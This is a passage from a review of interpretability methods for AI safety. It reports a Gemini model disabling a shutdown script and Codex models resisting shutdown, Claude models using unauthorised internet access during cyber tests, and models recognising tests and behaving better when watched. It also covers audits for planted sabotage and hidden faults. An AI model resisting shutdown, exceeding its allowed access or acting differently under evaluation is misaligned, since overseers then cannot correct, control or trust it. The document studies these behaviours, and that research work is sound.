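The effort required also depends on what a laboratory already has. DeepMind's team recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for researchers who have trained transcoders and can easily produce the graphs. Researchers who want to know how a model gets from a request to a refusal can also use a known direction as the target of a circuit search, as Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did.

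### Monitoring or steering a known behaviour

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in 2025, is the best-known use of steering in a safety examination. In Anthropic's alignment tests before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Lindsey's team took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, which Nanda describes as one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this single pair of prompts, although many researchers had hoped they would provide cleaner directions for abstract concepts.

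The model may have behaved worse because it no longer thought it was in a test, or because the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the 8% directly. Google DeepMind raises the second possibility but doubts that it applies here. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without causing blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests look for. That result fits either explanation, since those vectors may have suppressed only the mentions of tests and not the suspicion, or the first vector may have added something extra. Applying the first vector in situations that the model takes to be real would be a useful check. If misbehaviour increased there too, the vector would be doing more than removing the suspicion of a test.

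For monitoring, few methods outperform classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons could be used instead, without any training. They chose neurons based on which texts activate each one most and what it contributes to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

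Neurons could therefore be a good choice when no labelled examples exist. They also weaken the contrast between components and features, because an MLP neuron is a component that writes along a single direction. It adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap call such a neuron a steering vector that the context switches on.

### Finding the cause of an unexpected behaviour

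Reading what a model writes can be enough to explain its behaviour. Google DeepMind describes an investigation in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes disabled a shutdown script in the terminal, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown.

The model's written reasoning suggested that it resisted shutdown because it was confused by two instructions it couldn't follow together and sometimes gave priority to the maths, although its behaviour could look like an attempt at self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They had predicted this effect and confirmed it without examining any activations. The explanation may not apply to every model, because another organisation, Palisade, found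 that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even after this clarification.

This method fails when the model writes no reasoning or leaves out what matters. In the multiple-choice questions that Goel and colleagues studied, the only visible sign of a problem was a wrong answer letter, and connecting the errors to a refusal feature required tracing.

Several newer tools look for unstated reasoning without needing a hypothesis. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The design resembles an SAE, with text in place of the list of feature strengths.

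Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviours and revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. Training rewards a description for allowing a good reconstruction, not directly for being true, so each description is a hypothesis. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques. A further drawback is that the method requires training two additional models as large as the one under study.

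The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a simpler method that uses a single linear map to read out the concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. Researchers calculate the map by averaging Jacobians (matrices that record how small changes in an activation affect later ones) over many token positions. Some positions give very noisy results, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activations, fitted a separate map to each group and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor readouts. The improved lens more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Researchers still need to test the causal role of a word from the lens, as they do for an SAE feature.

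Sometimes most of the work is finding the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The larger search was practical because Claude had to review only 2% of the transcripts. Filtering transcripts first in this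 way would also suit methods that read activations.

This searching did not require interpretability. Lindsey cites the case because explaining such incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. An obvious question here is whether the models believed the simulation story.

### Editing weights narrowly

A developer may want a model to refuse more harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Steering is a poor tool for this, because it adds computation to every answer and makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests too. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) instead uses a circuit to choose which weights to change, so the edited model needs no further intervention.

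They ran the model on each harmful prompt twice, once followed by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a compliant answer. EAP-IG then scored the units in the MLP blocks by how much they contributed to the difference. The researchers kept the top 15% or 20% of units, whose output weights make up less than 5% of the model. Next, they fine-tuned two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, one with refusing openings and one with complying ones, and let only the selected weights change. The edited weights are

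θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ₀ is the original model, θ⁺ is the copy trained to refuse, θ⁻ is the copy trained to comply and α is the strength of the edit. Subtracting one copy from the other cancels changes that both share, such as adjustments to the format of the prompts.

Kasliwal and colleagues tested six Llama and Gemma chat models on five categories of request: crime, hate, health, legal advice and sexual content. They compared the edit with ordinary steering, conditional steering (which acts only when a classifier flags the prompt) and a similar weight edit that did not use the circuit. The table shows the percentages of harmful crime-related prompts and harmless prompts that two of the models refused.

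| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Gemma-3-4B, harmful | Gemma-3-4B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42.2 | 1.2 | 34.8 | 1.4 |
| Steering | 84.6 | 25.0 | 90.2 | 68.0 |
| Conditional steering | 81.8 | 1.8 | 78.4 | 19.4 |
| Weight edit without the circuit | 86.0 | 15.4 | 83.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight edit with the circuit | 83.6 | 2.6 | 90.8 | 2.8 |

The circuit-based edit was clearly better than ordinary steering. Conditional steering did about as well as the edit in Llama-3.1-8B but was unreliable elsewhere. With conditional steering, Llama-3.2-3B refused only 9.8% of harmful prompts about sexual content. The edit also had weak results, the lowest being 14.2% refusal of harmful health prompts in one model.

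Using a circuit to choose which weights to edit seems to help in some cases but not in all. The evidence comes from comparing the two weight edits, which changed the same type of weights. Kasliwal and colleagues credit the circuit with the improvement, and the crime results support them. But for sexual content in Llama-3.1-8B, both edits led the model to refuse about 64% of harmful prompts, and the edit that used the circuit caused more refusals of harmless prompts (7.2% against 3.8%).

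The edit did little damage to general ability. In Llama-3.1-8B, the crime edit changed scores on a general knowledge test from 63.1 to 64.1 and on school maths from 84.4 to 83.2. It also raised refusals on HarmBench, a benchmark that covers many kinds of harm, from 84.5% to 100%. The edit therefore seems better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones than at separating one kind of harm from another. This fits the finding in the same paper that the circuits for different categories share many units.

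The success of the edit doesn't show that the circuit is where the model decides to refuse. The selected units were concentrated in the early layers and the final layer, with few in the middle layers, where several other studies found the refusal signal. This is probably because both runs contained the same harmful request and differed only in the opening words of the answer. The search would therefore tend to select units that process or produce those words and miss units that detect harm.

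### Supporting a claim that a model is safe

Interpretability is much better at refuting a claim of safety than at supporting one, because every method leaves something out and could miss a dangerous tendency. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, one steering vector was enough to cast doubt on a perfect test result. Nanda thinks that fully reverse-engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception is too narrow an aim.

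How much a clean audit result means depends on how often the audit finds faults that exist. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and the audit never raises false alarms. If the audit finds 80% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.8), or about 5%. If it finds only 30%, the chance falls to about 15%.

Researchers can estimate this detection rate by planting faults in models and asking auditors who don't know what the faults are to find them, but the test has to be realistic. In one well-known exercise, the auditors had access to the training data, which included obviously suspicious documents, so some of the successful approaches amounted to an elaborate text search, as Google DeepMind points out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly address this problem. On a benchmark that uses an intentionally misaligned model,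 AI agents using their method did better than baselines and could succeed even without the training data.

Anthropic also tested its pre-release audits on models it had trained to sabotage the company, and its *Alignment Science Blog* reported in January 2026 that such audits can catch an overt saboteur. A model that concealed its sabotage would be a harder and more important test. Planted faults may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, so detection rates from these exercises probably overstate how often audits would catch unplanted faults.

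A fault may still be present after developers think they have removed it. Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score on a test of that knowledge would therefore be poor evidence that the model no longer has it.
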